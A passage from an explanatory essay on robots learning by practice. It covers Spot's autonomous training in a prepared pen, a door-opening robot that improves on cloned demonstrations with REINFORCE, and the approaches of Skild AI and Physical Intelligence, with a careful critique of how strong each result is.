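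The exact figures are uncertain because each learning curve comes from a single run on the robot, and Mendonca and colleagues do not give the number of trials behind the final success rates. Another run might have ranked the methods differently on some tasks. The researchers describe the table in the middle as the harder version, yet all three competing methods did better there than with the table in the corner. This may be chance, or the middle table may have been harder only in some respects.

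The final test was also easier than practice. During training, the policy included some randomness so that Spot would try different actions, and the bag started wherever it had last landed. For the test, the researchers removed the randomness and placed the object close to the opposite goal. Sweeping succeeded in less than half of attempts throughout training, compared with 80% in the test. The test result is a reasonable measure of what Spot had learned to do from a known starting point, but the training rate is probably a better guide to how it would handle a bag left anywhere in the pen.

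### Dropping the dustpan

For the dustpan, offline RL matched the full method's 60% without any further practice on the robot. Mendonca and colleagues suggest this was because Spot didn't have to walk during the task, so the script's successful attempts were all similar and easy to learn from. Successful attempts at the other three tasks, which involved moving a chair or sweeping a bag, probably varied more, and offline RL averaged only 13% on them.

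The two methods reached 60% in different ways. Offline RL stayed close to the script and pushed the dustpan down with the arm. The policy that practised on the robot learned to raise the dustpan and drop it so that it landed upright, which the script had never demonstrated.

This is a discovery, although it did not raise the success rate. It also depended on the reward, which measured only the height of the handle after Spot had let go. Someone who wanted Spot to set the dustpan down gently would have to add that to the reward.

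### What people supplied

Mendonca and colleagues call their system "fully autonomous". Spot collected its own data, software computed the rewards, and the robots put the objects back. But people had prepared the pen and the tasks in detail. They walked Spot around the pen to make a map, using five visual markers, and installed the railings and the fixed camera. They chose the goals and text prompts, designed a prior and a reward for each task, and adjusted some learning settings separately. For sweeping, they also provided a second robot.

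Most of this work was done once, before practice began. It could take far less labour than resetting a chair hundreds of times, especially if a robot needs to practise for weeks. The saving is smaller if every new task needs its own prior and reward formula.

Mendonca and colleagues describe human involvement during practice as minimal, but neither the thesis nor the earlier version of the paper includes a count of interventions. Spot may have needed less help than MEDAL++, since it could walk after objects and recharge itself, but there are no figures to confirm it.

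The researchers trained and tested Spot in the same pen, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Innovative Framework Drives Autonomous Learning and Task Mastery* describes as a "controlled environment". Sunlight changed during the day, and the chair's position and Spot's grip varied, so the policy had to work despite some disturbance. The researchers did not test Spot in an unfamiliar room, where it would not have the map and fixed camera.

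Mendonca and colleagues see the fixed camera and the programmed search as the main limitations. Spot learned only what to do once it had reached or grasped an object. If it also learned to search with its own cameras, it could practise in less structured places.

Mendonca hoped that general-purpose language and vision models would eventually supply much of the task knowledge that people had put into the priors. In 2024, these models were still too poor at judging the shapes of objects, reasoning about space and recognising the same object over time. Mendonca expected later models to overcome these problems, but thought robots would still need trial and error to learn precise movements and to find behaviours that no prior included, as Spot did when it dropped the dustpan.

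## The door-opening robot and the case for training before exploring

Spot practised in a pen that people had prepared for it, whereas the wheeled robot in *Adaptive Mobile Manipulation for Articulated Objects In the Open World* practised on doors, drawers, cabinets and refrigerators already in four buildings on the Carnegie Mellon campus. It also had a better start than Spot or ALAN, because people had already shown it how to open similar objects.

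The researchers mounted a six-jointed arm on a base that can drive in any direction. The robot had to be strong because some doors are heavy or have springs that push them shut. With an expert steering it by remote control, it opened a lever door and a knob door in all ten attempts. The Stretch RE1, a popular and slightly cheaper robot, failed all ten under expert control, so practice would not have helped it.

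### Copying 120 demonstrations

People first recorded ten demonstrations on each of 12 objects, 120 in all. There were three objects of each type: doors with levers, doors with knobs, hinged doors with fixed handles, and drawers. The researchers then used behaviour cloning to train a policy to copy them. Each demonstration in the set $D$ pairs a starting image $I$ with the actions $a$ that the person chose, and training makes those actions as probable as possible:

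$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{(I,a)\in D}\log\pi(a\mid I)$$

The cloned policy opened eight unfamiliar objects, two of each type, about half the time. These objects differed from the first 12 in appearance, weight or how their handles turned. The researchers also tried replaying the demonstration from whichever training object looked most similar. This worked at most 10% of the time on the two difficult doors where they tested it.

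### Why 25 attempts were enough

Controlling the whole robot takes nine numbers at every moment, six for the hand and three for the base. The researchers replaced this with a fixed routine based on how people open doors. The robot grasps the handle, then makes a short series of moves, choosing each from a list of three. "Unlock" moves the hand up or down while turning it, "rotate" only turns it, and "open" drives the base forwards or backwards. The policy sets how far each move goes with a number between −1 and 1, where the sign gives the direction.

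Software found the door and handle from text prompts, lined the robot's base up with the door and aimed for the middle of the handle. To grasp the handle, the policy only had to learn how far from the middle to grip it.

The policy chose the grasp and all the moves from a single image, and the robot carried them out without looking again. This meant it could not correct a pull that started to slip. But it also made learning much simpler. When Spot moved a chair, the algorithm had to work out which of up to 16 steps had helped. Here each attempt was one decision with a few numbers in it, so the researchers could use REINFORCE, a simple RL algorithm:

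$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid I)\big]$$

In this formula, $a$ is the whole plan and $R$ is its reward: 1 if the door opened, 0 if it didn't, and −1 if the robot had to stop for safety. Training makes successful plans more likely and unsafe ones less likely, while ordinary failures have no effect. Suppose the robot turns a lever clockwise four times without opening the door, then turns it anticlockwise and the door opens. Only the fifth attempt changes the policy, making the robot more likely to turn the lever anticlockwise.

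Each update also used an equal amount of demonstration data to keep a few attempts from pulling the policy too far from what people had shown it. The researchers updated the policy five times, once after every five attempts, so each object took 25 attempts and less than an hour. ALAN had needed 100 to 150 trajectories for each part of its kitchens, though it had no demonstrations or list of useful moves.

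Practice raised the average success rate on the eight objects from 50% to 95%. Success rose from about 70% to 100% on drawers and hinged doors with fixed handles, and from 10% to 90% on lever doors. The cloned policy had never opened one of the two lever doors, but after practice the robot opened it 80% of the time. Since the robot learned nothing from ordinary failures, it probably found its first success through random variation in its plans. Such variation would have been much less likely to open the door if the robot had been choosing nine numbers at every moment.

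The success rates for single doors are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten trials per door. The robot had just practised on these doors, so the rates do not show that it would do better on the next unfamiliar one. The researchers did not test RL without the demonstrations or without the fixed routine, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Rewards, resets and safety

In the main experiments, a person watched each attempt and gave the reward. Software handled most of the other work. After an attempt, the gripper let go and the robot drove back to its starting place, using a tracking camera on the base to estimate how far it had moved (visual odometry). The software then shifted the base slightly at random so that the policy would learn to cope with different starting positions. If the door was open, a script closed it.

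The arm was too cheap to sense force precisely, so the software monitored the electric current in its joints instead. When the current reached its limit, which meant the arm was straining against something, the software ended the attempt, returned the robot to its starting place and gave a reward of −1.

Giving 25 rewards is not much work, but someone has to be there. The researchers therefore tested whether CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, could replace the person. The software compared the final image with "door that is open" and "door that is closed", and gave a reward of 1 if "open" was the better match.

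The researchers tested this on one lever door and one knob door. With CLIP's rewards, the robot succeeded 80% of the time on both. When a person gave the rewards, it succeeded 100% of the time on the lever and 80% on the knob, an average of 90%. If there were ten trials per door, the whole difference comes from two failures on the lever.

This result is promising, but two doors are too few to show how reliable CLIP would be elsewhere. The script also closed the door only after a reward of 1, so if CLIP mistook an open door for a closed one, the next attempt could begin with the door still open.

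### Mendonca's argument for competence first

In the thesis, Mendonca describes the door-opener as part of a gradual shift towards giving robots stronger prior knowledge. LEXA explored using uncertainty alone and needed too many samples for a real robot. Each later project added more prior knowledge. The group rewarded ALAN for moving objects, on the assumption that this was worthwhile. It then used human videos, including for its shared world model, SWIM. People supplied even more knowledge for the mobile robots, including Spot's planners and scripts and the door-opener's fixed routine.

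Mendonca thinks engineers should concentrate on building competent initial policies until there is a large fleet of robots that can practise with little help. Learning by exploration needs a lot of data, and a few robots in a laboratory can't collect much. The initial policies only need to be good enough to do a limited set of useful jobs. Once companies deploy more robots and can leave them running for long hours, the robots could learn to do more by exploring. Engineers would still have to define rewards, limit what the robots may try and transfer what they learn back to a shared model.

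Mendonca says a robot could get a competent initial policy by copying demonstrations or by training in simulation. Mendonca is especially optimistic about RL in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots could explore without the drawbacks of real practice. But simulated objects often behave differently from real ones. Mendonca suggests that models trained on large amounts of video might eventually make better simulators, although in 2024 they still produced scenes that broke the laws of physics.

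Mendonca still wants robots to explore eventually, because trial and error can find behaviour that no prior contains.

The door experiment supports starting with a competent policy, since the robot had little left to learn. But it also shows that practice can be worthwhile without a fleet, because a single robot made large gains in under an hour. I think Mendonca's point about fleets is much stronger for discovering new tasks, where most attempts produce nothing useful, than for improving at a known one.

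### Skild AI: broad training, then self-play in simulation

Pathak's company, Skild AI, now trains a general model first and adds trial and error later. In Wessling's *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (2026), Pathak lists four sources of training data: remote-controlled robots, videos of people, simulation, and gloves that record a person's hand movements. The company uses all four because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. For example, videos of people are plentiful and varied, but a robot can't copy them directly. Remote control produces data from a real robot, but slowly.

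The result is S1, which Skild AI released in August 2026. A person shows S1 a video of a task, and it attempts the task without further training. This is in-context learning, in which a model uses an example in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes a robot that began potting a plant 11 minutes after a person started recording the demonstration.

Skild AI also compared video prompts with written instructions, using policies trained on 100,000 hours of data. On tasks not in the training data, the policy with video prompts succeeded at 66% of steps, against 9% for the one with written instructions. People stepped in after failures so that the company could score the remaining steps. Alone, S1 would finish far fewer than 66% of long tasks. If a task had ten independent steps, a policy with a 66% chance at each would complete all ten less than 2% of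 the time. Extra training still helped the policy with written instructions, and 2,000 demonstrations of the new tasks raised its success rate to 86%.

Pathak told Wessling that an earlier version of the model let a humanoid adapt "on the fly" when a limb broke. This learning from experience is temporary because the recent experience goes into the model's prompt and does not change its weights. For more lasting improvement, Skild AI says it feeds live experience from robots back into pre-training, though it gives no figures for how much.

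Skild AI may be getting closer to the fleet that Mendonca had in mind. Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, reports that it has hundreds of robots in factories. The company says S1 is at work with some commercial partners, and Crow (2026), in *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*, reports a test at an NVIDIA factory in Houston and a planned rollout by 2027. But a factory robot has less freedom to experiment than one in a laboratory, because its mistakes can hold up production. Pathak called deployment "a high priority" but said the technology was "not quite" ready for people's homes.

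Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes how S1 learned soccer by trial and error in simulation, playing against recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years. That is about 1.2 million hours, or more than 80,000 times as long as Spot's longest training runs. Only scoring earned a reward, yet the players learned to shield the ball, tackle and dribble past defenders. The company then transferred the policy to a real humanoid, which played against a person.

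Before these matches, S1 practised drills such as dribbling and kicking, each with its own reward and a human example to follow, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026). This follows the order Mendonca recommended, with basic competence before discovery, and virtual players did the exploring.

Skild AI argues that training on human data limits a robot to human ability, and that self-play could take it further. Soccer suits self-play because a simulator can easily keep score and restart the match, while household tasks are harder to simulate and score. The company says it is extending self-play to everyday tasks, and its plan allows for RL in either simulation or deployment after pre-training.

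### Physical Intelligence: practice on real robots

Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, has published more about practice on real robots. Its *π∗0.6* (2025) says it is fairly easy to get a robot to succeed half the time by copying demonstrations, which is about how often the door-opener succeeded at first. Getting it to succeed every time is much harder, because a small mistake puts the robot in a situation the demonstrations did not cover, where it is likely to make a bigger mistake.

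*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's answer, a method called Recap. It starts with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers train the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, fine-tune it for one task, then let it practise. People sometimes take over to correct its mistakes.

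Recap has to work out which actions in a long attempt were good. A second model, the value function $V$, predicts how many steps remain, as a negative number. The software uses it to calculate each action's advantage:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1}r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Each step has a reward $r_k$ of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. Suppose a robot folding a shirt has 100 steps left, so $V$ is −100. If it has 80 left after ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100, or 10, because it made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten. If it instead crumples the shirt and has 110 left after those ten steps, the advantage is −20. The software labels each action positive or negative by comparing its advantage with a threshold, and the model trains on both kinds. During use, the software always prompts the model for positive actions.

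For folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, without human corrections. This practice let the robots fold 50% more items per hour. Practice also more than doubled the number of espresso drinks the robot made per hour. Each round of box assembly had 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. These are far more attempts than the door-opener's 25, but the tasks took 5 to 15 minutes and had no fixed routine to simplify them.

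People still had to judge success, correct mistakes and reset the scene, and Amin and colleagues say the system is "not fully autonomous". Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives an idea of how much time this can take. There, a small policy learned to adjust the large model's actions during the most delicate part of a task, much as Spot's policy adjusted its prior while sweeping. Learning to plug in an Ethernet cable took two hours, with only 15 minutes of robot data and the rest spent on resets and other overhead.

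Physical Intelligence's robots practise in the real world after their model has been pre-trained on demonstrations, and the data from that practice can also improve the company's next general model. *π0.7* (2026) describes a single model trained partly on experience from Recap, with each attempt labelled for speed and quality. The model matched the separate Recap models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

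Physical Intelligence expects robots to learn new behaviours from demonstrations and perfect them through practice. Mendonca wanted a broader role for exploration. Recap finds new solutions only through human corrections and randomness in the policy, an approach Amin and colleagues call relatively naive. Practice can still take a robot beyond its demonstrations. After the robot trained on the Ethernet task, half of its attempts were faster than any human demonstration.
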